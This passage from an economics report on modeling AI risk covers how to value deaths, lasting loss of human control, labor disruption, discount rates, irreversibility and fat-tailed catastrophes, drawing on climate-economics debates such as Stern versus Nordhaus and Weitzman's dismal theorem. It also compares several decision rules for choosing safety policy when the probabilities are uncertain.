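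The asteroid figure is weak evidence for such a low value, though. Someone who pays $30 for a smoke alarm that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 10,000 may value their life at more than $300,000, because they might have been willing to pay more for the alarm. Chevalier deals with this by assuming that more spending would have bought more safety at the same price, but she acknowledges that the returns may have been falling.

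She also gives reasons why a country might spend less on protection than its citizens' lives are worth to them. Voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and each country would like others to pay for protection that covers everyone. Low spending does not seem to reflect indifference, since a 2023 survey found that 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's highest priority. These obstacles would be worse for AI, because the probability is disputed and a country that slows down gives up profits. The comparison is better evidence of what governments will spend than of what they should spend.

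Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also asks whether extinction is just the sum of individual deaths. We can't answer this with the VSL, because a worker who accepts a small risk for higher pay expects family, friends and country to carry on. If people care about that continuity, adding up their individual prices gives too low a total.

### Losing control without dying

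Lashkari also asks about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of economic and political power. Loss of control could end similarly, with people living comfortably under AI systems they could never overrule. Economists estimate the VSL from the wages of workers who choose between safer and riskier jobs. No similar data exist for pricing this kind of loss of control, because no one has ever bought or sold a small change in the chance that humanity permanently loses the power to govern itself.

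A modeler could count such a loss as a fraction of a death and vary the fraction to see how much the results change. The choice of fraction has a very large effect in Jones's baseline.

| How bad permanent disempowerment is, compared with death | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 15.8% |
| Half as bad | 8.3% |
| A quarter as bad | 0.6% |
| A fifth as bad | 0 |

A survey could ask people for the fraction, but nobody has lived the life they would be judging. Many would probably give very different answers depending on whether the description stressed the comfort or the loss of power.

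### Whose dollars and whose lives

A plain sum of dollars can make labor disruption disappear. Suppose that displaced workers earning $40,000 a year lose $1.1 trillion, and that shareholders with incomes of $320,000 gain the same amount. The total is zero. The η in DICE's welfare formula offers a way to count the harm, by giving more weight to poorer people's dollars:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

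With a reference income of $80,000 and GATE's η of 1.45, a dollar counts as $2.73 for the workers and $0.13 for the shareholders. The workers' weighted loss is about $3.0 trillion and the shareholders' weighted gain about $0.15 trillion, a net loss of nearly $2.9 trillion. Verschuere and Cameron's conclusion that AI's gains more than cover the harm to workers would need to be rechecked with these weights, since they say companies have received the gains so far.

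The case against weights is that a government can redistribute money directly. It could let AI raise output, tax the winners and compensate the workers who lose out, which may be cheaper than blocking a useful technology. But this argument holds only if those workers actually receive the compensation, because the unweighted total assumes they do.

Valuing lives raises a similar problem, because richer people can pay more for safety. Chevalier notes that VSL estimates for Europe are about half the American ones, roughly in line with the difference in GDP per person. In a country with a tenth of US income, the US VSL of $14.2 million would become $1.4 million if VSL rose in proportion to income. If it rose with the square root of income, which is close to some estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite, it would be $4.5 million. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would count as a loss of $1.4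 trillion in the United States but $0.14 trillion to $0.45 trillion in the poorer country.

The income weights can reverse this. With η at 1, a dollar in the poorer country counts ten times as much, which brings the $1.4 million back to $14.2 million but raises the $4.5 million to $45 million. A modeler who weights lost wages but not the VSL would still value poorer people's lives less than richer people's, despite giving their lost wages more weight. Martin and Pindyck avoid the issue by assuming that everyone consumes the same amount, but that assumption doesn't help with AI harms that cross borders.

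A single worldwide VSL is the simplest choice for epidemics and loss of control, since the same event could kill people in every country. But a figure near the American one could justify safety measures when people in poor countries would much rather have clinics or clean water. A single VSL is better suited to comparing harms than to deciding who should pay to prevent them. Shulman and Thornley point out that some programs would cost too much for the United States alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

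A similar dispute concerns whether the value of a life should depend on age. The Federal Register (2026) records criticism of a US product safety regulator's proposal to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, which the regulator was moving to drop. Valuing children's lives more highly could change the ranking of two epidemics with equal death tolls if one mostly killed children.

### Losses that people refuse to trade

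Some people think no amount of extra consumption makes up for killing someone or for taking away a people's right to govern itself, so they consider it a moral mistake to add these losses to lost wages in a model. The objection is stronger when the people at risk haven't consented. The VSL is estimated largely from the choices of people who took a risk in return for pay, but people in a country that builds no advanced AI haven't agreed to the risks and may get none of the profits.

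The usual reply is that governments already make such trades whenever they set a budget. If a government refuses to spend $100 million on a measure that would prevent 50 expected deaths, it has implicitly valued preventing each death at less than $2 million. Declining to put a money value on lives can also lead to their being given a very low one. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that this set the value of expected lives saved at zero and called it "unprecedented."

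Governments have also put prices on moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley describe a US Justice Department rule on wheelchair access to buildings. The department argued that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs even if people who did not use wheelchairs would each pay only pennies for that access. For another rule, it estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape in prisons.

The reply is right about budgets, but a government that turns down one safety measure reveals only a limit on what it will pay in that case. This does not show that the limit was fair, or that money could compensate the people who bear the risk. It also gives no reason to think that a price inferred from road safety would apply to the loss of self-government.

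Modelers can avoid naming a price by setting a budget and looking for the greatest safety within it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does this for an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. A regulator caps the services customers may lose, then minimizes the chance of a catastrophic loss of control. In the main scenario, the cap is 11.5% of the services customers would otherwise receive during the dangerous period. Giving up that much, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

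These probabilities are assumptions, and the model does not include a value for a life. But customers give up about 0.5% of their services for each percentage point of risk removed in the first case, and about 1% in the second. A regulator who sets the cap at 11.5% rather than 20% still has to decide that the extra safety is not worth the extra services.

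## Weighing harms that arrive at different times

A price of $14.2 million for a life applies to a death this year. AI might displace workers within a few years and escape human control decades later, if ever, so a model also needs a rule for comparing losses at different dates.

### The Ramsey rule

Climate economists usually get their discount rate from a formula that goes back to work by Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and philosopher, in 1928:

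r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly discount on people's welfare just because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η again sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year and η is 2, an extra dollar does about 4% less good each year, so even a society with no pure time preference would discount future income at 4%.

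Economists have argued for decades about the inputs. In 2006, a review led by Nicholas Stern for the British government called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions, while the best policy in Nordhaus's models started gradually. The discount rate explains most of the difference. Stern set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, and Nordhaus's model at the time used 1.5% and 2. With growth of 2%, Stern's inputs give a rate of 2.1% and Nordhaus's give 5.5%. At those rates, $100 of damage a century from now is worth $12 and 41 cents today, respectively.

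Stern chose his inputs on ethical grounds. He gave no weight to impatience, and UK government guidance describes his 0.1% as an allowance for the chance of human extinction. Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched what people earn on their savings. One argument for doing so, given in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), is that people today could invest at the market rate and use the proceeds to compensate those who suffer the damage later. If preventing the damage returns less than that investment, future people would prefer the investment. But nobody has promised to set the money aside, and it could not compensate anyone after an extinction.

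Stern's inputs also lead to an awkwardly high savings rate. In a simple economy where savings always earn 4%, they imply that people should save 97.5% of their income for their descendants. Raising η from 1 to 2 lowers the figure to about 49%, so the low ρ is only part of the cause.

### What one percentage point did to the price of carbon

The EPA calculated the social cost of carbon at three starting discount rates, each with its own ρ and η.

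| Starting discount rate | ρ | η | Cost per metric ton emitted in 2020 (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | $120 |
| 2.0% | 0.20% | 1.24 | $190 |
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $340 |

Lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly triples the price. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that some older climate models exaggerated this effect because they assumed too long a delay between emissions and warming.

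The EPA used market evidence, as Nordhaus had, but its inputs were close to Stern's because interest rates had fallen. After inflation, ten-year US government bonds returned between 1.6% and 2.0% a year from 1991 to 2020, depending on how expected inflation is measured. Surveys of economists also point to about 2%. In one survey, their most common answer for ρ itself was zero and the median was 0.5%.

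US agencies no longer use these prices. President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had set the government's earlier estimates. In May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) told agencies not to put a money value on emissions, even where a court requires them to count the tons. Clark argued that the uncertainties, including the discount rate, were too great. The order revoked the central figure of $190, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025).

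The administration has since claimed savings of $1.3 trillion from ending greenhouse gas rules for vehicles. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, points out that this figure includes none of the rules' benefits. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the repeal will instead cost Americans more than $700 billion over 25 years. Disagreement about the discount rate is a good reason to show results at several rates, as the EPA did, but not to count the damage as zero, since none of the disputed rates would justify that. Governments could dismiss the future harms estimated by an integrated assessment model of AI in the same way.

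### Fast growth and future job losses

Climate economists argue over discount rates a few percentage points apart. AI could change the rate by much more if it brought explosive growth. With ρ = 1% and η = 2, growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 5%, and growth of 10% gives 21%. Under continuous compounding, a loss t years away is multiplied by e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. A $1,000 loss of income 20 years from now therefore counts as about $370 today in the slow-growing economy and $15 in the fast-growing one.

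If wages had kept up with the economy, a lost job would cost more dollars by then. Measured as a year of earnings rather than a fixed sum, the loss would keep 55% of its weight with 2% growth, but still only 11% with 10% growth.

But the 21% rate assumes that the people who bear the loss are getting richer by 10% a year, and displaced workers may not be. If their consumption stays flat, g is zero for them, the rate is 1%, and a fixed loss 20 years away keeps 82% of its weight. If their consumption falls by 1% a year, the rate is −1% and a future loss counts for more than a present one of the same size. In a future like Korinek and Suh's, where wages collapse as output soars, discounting workers' losses at a rate based on the economy's growth would seriously understate them. A modeler can correct this by using each group's own growth rate. Income weights measured against the average income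 of the same future year make the same correction, so using both would count the effect twice.

### Why future deaths keep their weight

Richer people will pay more to stay alive, which offsets much of the discounting. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption:

v(c) = ū × c^(η−1) + 1/(1−η)

Jones writes γ where this formula has η. Consumption, c, equals 1 for the average American today, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption, so v is 6. With η = 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes v = 7c − 1. The multiple v rises with consumption, so the dollar value of a year of life, v × c, grows roughly with the square of consumption.

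After 20 years of 10% growth, consumption is 7.4 times as high and a year of life is worth 62 times as many dollars. This higher dollar value almost cancels the discount.

| | Growth of 2% | Growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate for consumption | 5% | 21% |
| Weight of a fixed income loss 20 years away | 37% | 1.5% |
| Dollar value of a year of life in 20 years | 2.3 times today's | 62 times today's |
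| Weight of a lost year of life 20 years away | 86% | 94% |

The growth rate of the value of life approaches ηg over time, which leaves only ρ to discount lives. At 1% a year, ρ alone would reduce a life's weight to 82% after 20 years. The weights in the table are a little higher because, in Jones's formula, a richer life also contains somewhat more welfare.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in 20 years AI will cause $1 trillion of lost income and an epidemic that kills 20,000 people, worth $284 billion at today's VSL. With 2% growth, the present values are about $370 billion for the income and $245 billion for the deaths. With 10% growth, they are $15 billion for the income and $266 billion for the deaths. The epidemic therefore counts for two-thirds as much as the income loss at 2% growth, but almost 18 times as much at 10%.

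The size of the shift in the ranking depends on how quickly the value of life rises with income. Jones's formula makes it rise about twice as fast as income in percentage terms. If it rose only in proportion to income, a death 20 years away would keep 11% of its weight under fast growth. If it rose with the square root of income, as some estimates suggest, the death would keep 4%. A modeler who uses η = 2 for discounting and one of these slower figures for the value of life is combining inconsistent assumptions, and should at least report the result both ways.

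### Keeping extinction risk out of the discount rate

An easy way to include the danger from AI, suggested by Stern's 0.1%, is to add the yearly chance of extinction to ρ. This is sound if policy cannot affect the danger. If there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be around to enjoy later benefits, those benefits should count for 1% less with each year of delay. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the British Treasury's version of the Ramsey rule, which has a separate term, L, for risks of this kind.

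If policy can change the risk of extinction, adding that risk to ρ hides the main benefit of safety work. Suppose ρ is 1%, the risk of extinction is another 1% a year, and people would otherwise have constant welfare forever. That future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of welfare. A program that permanently halves the risk raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, a gain of one-third. A modeler who had fixed ρ at 2% would find no gain, and worse, a higher risk would make the future look less worth protecting.

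The model should instead track the probability of survival separately and let policy change it. Jones does this with a survival probability of e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk and T is the number of years society uses the dangerous AI. Risks that AI policy doesn't affect, such as asteroids, can stay in ρ.

### When nobody knows how fast the economy will grow

Nobody knows whether AI will bring growth of 2% or 10%, which correspond to discount rates of 5% and 21%. A modeler should average the weights that these rates give to a future loss, rather than the rates themselves, because the weights multiply the losses. If the two growth rates are equally likely, an income loss 20 years away keeps an average of 19% of its value (halfway between 37% and 1.5%). Using the average discount rate of 13% would leave only 7%.

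| Years until the loss | Average weight | Single rate that gives the same weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 36% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 19% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 4% | 6.4% |

The equivalent rate falls with time because discounted losses in the fast-growing future soon shrink to almost nothing, so the average then depends mostly on losses in the slow-growing one. Governments have used this argument to justify declining rates. According to Oxera, Britain's standard rate in 2020 was 3.5%, falling for effects more than 30 years away.

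A declining rate taken from a table would still give the wrong answer for AI, because the size of the harm also depends on growth. Suppose that income losses in 20 years are $2 trillion if AI produces fast growth and $0.2 trillion if it doesn't. Multiplying the average loss by the average weight gives $211 billion. Discounting each case at its own rate gives only $52 billion, because the larger loss occurs with fast growth, when an extra dollar matters less. The EPA report discounts each simulated future at its own growth rate for this reason. Applying this method to AI would require using the workers' own growth rate, which could reverse the result.

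### Harms within ten years

Many people who worry about AI expect its harms soon, and over ten years the old climate dispute about discounting hardly matters. An income loss a decade away keeps 81% of its weight with Stern's inputs and 58% with Nordhaus's. These weights differ by a factor of 1.4, while the skeptics' and the worried participants' estimates of existential risk from AI differ by a factor of 170. Explosive growth is an exception, since at 21% a year the same loss keeps only 12% of its weight.

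Permanent losses are another exception, even if they begin tomorrow. The harm from extinction or a lasting loss of self-government continues through every later year, and ρ determines how much those years count in total. An endless stream of constant welfare counts as much as 100 undiscounted years if ρ is 1%, and 1,000 if ρ is 0.1%. Counting only people alive today removes most of this difference, since someone with 40 years left loses the equivalent of 33 years at the higher rate and 39 at the lower.

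The moral argument about ρ is mainly about people not yet born. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount their welfare merely because they live later. If ρ is 1% a year, one death today outweighs 148 equally bad deaths five centuries from now, and nothing obvious about the later victims justifies this. Defenders of a positive ρ reply that living people are in fact impatient and that a zero rate could demand enormous sacrifices from every generation.

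These replies explain why a government might limit the sacrifices it asks of people alive today, but they don't show that a later death is less bad. It seems better to set ρ close to zero for lives and put any limit on sacrifice into the budget, where voters can see it.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

Discounting normally favors taking benefits early, but the chance of permanent damage can make it better to wait. Suppose a new AI system would add $100 billion a year to consumption, worth $2 trillion today at a 5% discount rate, but has a 20% chance of also doing $6 trillion of permanent damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of $0.8 trillion ($2 trillion − 0.2 × $6 trillion), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If two years of testing would reveal for certain whether the system would do this damage, waiting is worth $1.45 trillion (0.8 × $2 trillion, discounted for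 two years), because the developer would release it only if it was safe.

The advantage of waiting depends on the damage being permanent and on testing producing new information. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system after two years, with total damage of $0.5 trillion, immediate release would be worth $1.54 trillion, more than waiting. Two years of delay with no new information would just reduce $0.8 trillion to $0.72 trillion.

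*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) develops this idea for a technology that spreads through many sectors. Society learns about the dangers over time, and after a disaster some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. The best policy is then to adopt it gradually. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can call for slower adoption, because a disaster would do more harm. This analysis fits loss of control well. It also fits open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. By contrast, a company that replaces its clerks with software could hire people again, though the workers may never recover their lost earnings.

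The main reply is that delay also harms people. If higher incomes are AI's only benefit, Jones finds this reply weak unless η is low. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With η = 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With η = 2, the best choice is to stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start at either value of η.

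Medical progress changes the answer, because longer lives do not lose their value as people get richer. Jones finds that if AI sharply reduced death rates, people might accept a large risk of extinction in exchange. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, and the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save the same number of people alive today. That is a small fraction of the risk for someone who puts it at 20%, but more than half of it for someone who puts it at 0.12%. A delay might also not reduce the risk at all, if less careful developers used the time to catch up.

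## Handling rare outcomes with extreme losses

Suppose that every successful attack with AI-assisted weapons kills at least 1,000 people, and that larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate. A power law describes this pattern:

chance that an attack kills more than x people = (1,000 / x)^a

The exponent a sets how quickly the chance falls as the death toll rises. Doubling the death toll cuts the chance to a quarter when a is 2, and to a little under half when a is 1.1. Attacks that kill more than x people account for a fraction (1,000 / x)^(a − 1) of all expected deaths.

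| | a = 1.1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the median attack | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| Average deaths per attack | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that an attack kills over a million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of expected deaths from attacks killing over a million | 50% | 0.1% |

The median attack is similar in both columns. But when a is 1.1, half of all expected deaths come from attacks so rare that a country could go centuries without one. Economists call this a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.

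Analysts can't tell from a short record which column is right. If the true exponent a is 1.1 and five attacks are on record, the standard estimate of a has a 90% chance of falling between 0.6 and 2.8. A hundred attacks would give a much better estimate, but only for attacks of the sizes that had occurred. There is a 95% chance that none of the hundred would have killed over a million people, in which case the average would be about 5,500 deaths per attack, half the true figure. Analysts would have to assume that the same curve continues beyond the largest attack on record. It can't continue forever, because with a at 1.1, a fifth of the expected deaths would come from attacks that kill more people than the 8 billion in the world.

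### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that climate models had this problem in an extreme form. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, imagined two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is C. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption at the later date:

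price of a sure future unit = β × average of C^(−η)

β discounts for time. C^(−η) is marginal utility, the value of one more unit to people who consume C. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. The theorem then takes four steps.

1. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose spread is known. Very low values of C are so unlikely that the average is finite.
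2. In reality nobody knows the spread, and scientists have to estimate it from a limited number of studies. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the evidence turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail.
3. As C approaches zero, marginal utility rises faster than probability falls. Suppose the probability falls with the tenth power of the logarithmic loss. Far out in the tail, going from a hundredth to a thousandth of today's consumption makes an outcome about 58 times less likely, but an extra unit becomes 100 times as valuable. The next tenfold drop makes the outcome only 18 times less likely, and the value rises another 100 times.
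4. The average is therefore infinite, and people today should be willing to give up nearly everything for a sure unit of future consumption.

More studies make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them changes the fourth step. Changing the discount rate doesn't change it either, because β multiplies an infinite number. Weitzman concluded that the debate over discounting might matter less than the debate over how bad things could get.

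He did not recommend spending everything. To keep the price finite, he put a floor, D, under consumption:

D = [1 + (η − 1) × λ]^(−1/(η−1))

Here λ is like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole, measured as a multiple of consumption per person. Weitzman put the figure for one person at about 100, which gives a floor of 1% of today's consumption when η is 2. He presumed that the figure for civilization was much higher. The exact theorem is that the price grows without limit as λ does.

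So the answer depends on the cap. With η at 2 and a single catastrophe of probability q, the most that society would pay to avoid it is:

share of consumption = qλ / (1 + qλ)

For a risk of 0.5% and a λ of 1,000, Weitzman got 83%. The same equation gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000, and he doubted that anyone could estimate λ more precisely than to within a factor of ten. Other modelers have imposed caps with less discussion. Cai describes a version of DICE with random shocks to growth that replaces the bell curve with a bounded distribution to keep expected welfare finite.

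### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, answered that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One is that the tail must be fat enough for the value of η. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, had tested this on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found a power law with an exponent of about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for the very worst. For such a power law, average marginal utility becomes infinite once η reaches the exponent (Nordhaus puts the threshold one point higher). Climate modelers mostly use an η of 2 or less, so the average stays finite, though 2 is close to the exponent for the worst disasters. His data come from wars, revolutions and collapsing commodity prices in countries that survived them, so they are weak evidence about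 something that has never happened.

His other objection is that the theorem does not include any policy. It is about the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, which no climate policy can deliver. For example, if nobody could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the budget for asteroid defense, however terrible they would be.

Nordhaus also suggests a test that could be used in modeling AI harm. A city writing building codes might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for 1,000 and 10,000 years to see whether the best code keeps changing. In the power-law example, a modeler could ignore all attacks that kill over 1 million people, then raise the cutoff to 100 million and 8 billion. When a is 2, the average stays at about 2,000 deaths. When a is 1.1, it climbs from 5,500 to 7,500 to 8,800, because the rarest, deadliest attacks account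 for much of the average.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, attacked the idea of infinite marginal utility. An extra unit of consumption must be worth a great deal to someone close to starvation, but "very large" is different from infinite. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C, and stopped marginal utility from rising beyond some temperature. His formulas, with η at 2, give these averages:

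| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 91% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | – | 13.0 | infinite |

With a low cap, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because it puts more probability on moderately bad warming. Pindyck concludes that the shape of the tail alone does not determine policy. His table also supports Weitzman's complaint, since the values in the fat-tailed column nearly triple as the cap rises from 5 °C to 20 °C, and modelers cannot choose the cap based on observations.

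Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, thinks that the theorem can survive the objections about policy and about fat tails. If a policy only shifts the odds of disaster, for example, welfare can be infinitely bad at every level of spending. With damage that rises with the square of temperature and one common estimate of the tail for warming, this happens once η reaches 1.5. Millner's own solution is a utility function that stays finite at zero consumption:

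U = ζ × (ν + c/η)^(1−η)

Here c is consumption, ζ sets the scale, and ν keeps marginal utility from growing without limit. In his example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 cuts the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, and raising it further makes little difference. He admits that choosing ν is an ethical judgment about how bad a catastrophe is. Bounding each person's utility may not be enough, because if people differ in how averse they are to risk, the few most averse can still dominate the sum.

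Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. His critics have the stronger argument on the technicalities, because there are several reasonable ways to remove the infinity. With all of them, however, the result still depends on a cap that somebody has to choose.

### What happened when modelers added tipping points

For years, climate economists mentioned tipping points mostly as a caveat. *The risk of climate ruin* attributes the lack of work on their social and economic consequences to the difficulty of modeling abrupt change. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) found 52 papers that modeled at least one tipping point, but only 21 had a basis in physical science. Some of the others represented tipping points by subtracting an arbitrary share of world output.

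Dietz and colleagues rebuilt the better models of eight tipping points inside a single IAM and ran it 10,000 times. The expected social cost of carbon rose 24.5%, from $52 to $65 a tonne. Methane from the seabed and carbon from thawing permafrost accounted for most of the increase. When they also varied the scenarios and other assumptions, the average increase was 42.8%, and the cost at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs.

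Their results show the same gap between typical and average outcomes as the power law. With η at 2, the median increase was 22%, but a few extreme runs raised the average to 58%.

These figures are probably too low. The loss of the Amazon rainforest adds only 0.1% in the model, which counts just the carbon released. Keen and colleagues objected that the estimates could not be reconciled with the scientific literature. In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) agreed that they were "probable underestimates," since the published models omit some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of harm. They also pointed out that their results covered only the extra damage from tipping points, which their critics seemed to have mistaken for the total damage from warming.

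Cai cites a 2016 model in which five interacting tipping points raise the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. In another serious attempt to include catastrophe, the cost rises by only a quarter. The 2022 paper *Climate Endgame* called for more research on the extreme cases.

### Whether the theorem applies to AI

Weitzman's 2009 list of possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems." He thought the theorem's relevance should be judged case by case, based on how much people know about the limits of the damage. Astronomers know the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have struck, so the distribution of possible asteroid damage has a thin tail. People have little evidence about the limits of the damage from a first-ever experiment on the whole planet.

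By that standard, the theorem has little bearing on labor disruption, since workers can't lose more than they earn. Deaths from an attack are also limited, by the world's population of about 8 billion. With that limit, the average in the power-law example falls from 11,000 deaths to about 9,000 when a = 1.1, and it would stay finite even if a were below 1.

Loss of control is the most likely candidate, but it doesn't fit Weitzman's argument very well either. His infinite expected loss comes from survivors whose consumption approaches zero. After a loss of control, people might all die, or they might live comfortably without any say in their future. A modeler can assign either outcome a large but finite loss, which makes the expected loss finite too. The probability and size of the loss are still open to dispute, and Weitzman's formula shows how the most that society would pay depends on both.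 The 0.12% and 20% risks are the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics and worried participants.

| λ | Risk of 0.12% (skeptics) | Risk of 0.5% | Risk of 20% (worried participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 33% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 83% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 98% | 99.95% |

These payments would remove the whole risk at once, so they are much higher than the spending in Jones's model. Only the product of q and λ matters, so a tenfold disagreement about the value of civilization has the same effect as a tenfold disagreement about the probability.

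λ depends mainly on whether people who might live later count. Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture, contrasts two views described by the philosopher Derek Parfit. On a person-affecting view, extinction harms only those alive when it happens, so a λ of about 100 might do. On the total view, it also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. If 8 trillion people would otherwise live, 1,000 for each person alive now, λ rises to about 100,000, and even the skeptics' 0.12% would justify giving up 99% of consumption.

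Millner prefers a rule between these extremes, critical-level utilitarianism, in which an extra life adds only the amount by which its welfare exceeds a fixed critical level. If a typical life has a welfare of 10 and the critical level is 8, each future person adds 2. This makes the loss from extinction much smaller, but somebody still has to choose the critical level.

### When people dispute the probabilities

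Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes. Millner notes that many theorists do not think people should rely on expected utility in that situation. Several other decision rules are available, and the invented example below shows how they can lead to different choices. Each row is one way to use a safety budget, and each column is a future in which one harm turns out to be severe. The figures are total losses in trillions of dollars, including the cost of the policy.

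| Policy | Mass job losses | Large attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain workers | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Strengthen defenses against attacks | 8 | 6 | 96 |
| Restrict AI development | 30 | 32 | 70 |
| Split the budget | 5 | 12 | 85 |

Expected value depends on probabilities, so a modeler can calculate it separately for each set that someone defends (a "prior"). Suppose skeptics put the three futures at 90%, 9.88% and 0.12%. Retraining then has the lowest expected loss, $3.9 trillion. If worried people put them at 60%, 20% and 20%, splitting the budget has the lowest, $22.4 trillion. A modeler who averages the two priors will choose retraining if the skeptics' prior gets more than about 60% of the weight, and the split otherwise, but the modeler can't get that weight from the table.

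Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it picks restricting AI, because that policy's worst loss, $70 trillion, is the smallest of the four. It would pick the same policy even if the chance of loss of control were one in a trillion, although restricting AI leads to losses at least $12 trillion higher than any other policy's in each of the other two futures.

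Minimax regret compares each policy's loss with the loss under the best policy for the future that occurs. If an attack comes, for instance, a government that had paid for retraining loses $20 trillion when it could have lost $6 trillion, a regret of $14 trillion. The largest regrets are $30 trillion for retraining, $26 trillion for defenses, $28 trillion for restriction and $15 trillion for the split, so a government using this rule would choose the split. The rule's weakness is that adding a policy to the table can change the regrets of all the others, and therefore change the choice.

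Robust decision making looks for a policy that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible. If the government can accept a loss of up to $10 trillion, stronger defenses stay within that limit in two futures, retraining and the split in one each, and restriction in none. Analysts then study where the leading policy fails, in this case loss of control, and try to revise it. But the choice depends on the limit, because at $90 trillion the split and restriction are acceptable in every future and stronger defenses are not.

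Each of the four policies ranks first under at least one rule. For AI, expected value under several priors seems the best starting point, because it is the only one of these methods that responds when evidence changes the odds. Regret is a useful second check, since it shows what a government would lose by trusting the wrong forecasters. Maximin is hard to defend as the main rule, because anyone can change which policy it recommends by adding a worse scenario to the table.

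### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A well-known weakness of expected value is that even a tiny chance of a large enough loss outweighs everything else. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the utility function that Weitzman started with, the world should pay whether the chance of impact is one in 10 billion or one in 10^20.

A finite λ deals with that case, but the problem returns when future populations are large. The Australian Treasury lecture cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for everyone who has ever lived, or about 10^29 people. Counting them all at full value would raise λ to about 10^21. Under the formula, society should then give up 93% of its consumption to remove a one-in-10^20 chance of extinction. A sufficiently large hypothetical disaster could therefore justify spending the whole safety budget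 on preventing it, leaving nothing for retraining or hospital networks.

One answer is that the risk from AI is not tiny. Even the skeptics' 0.12% is several hundred times the chance that a very large asteroid will hit the Earth in the next two centuries, and governments already spend money to guard against asteroids. Jones's simulations also supported substantial spending even without counting future people. These are good arguments for AI safety budgets in general, but they don't fix the method.

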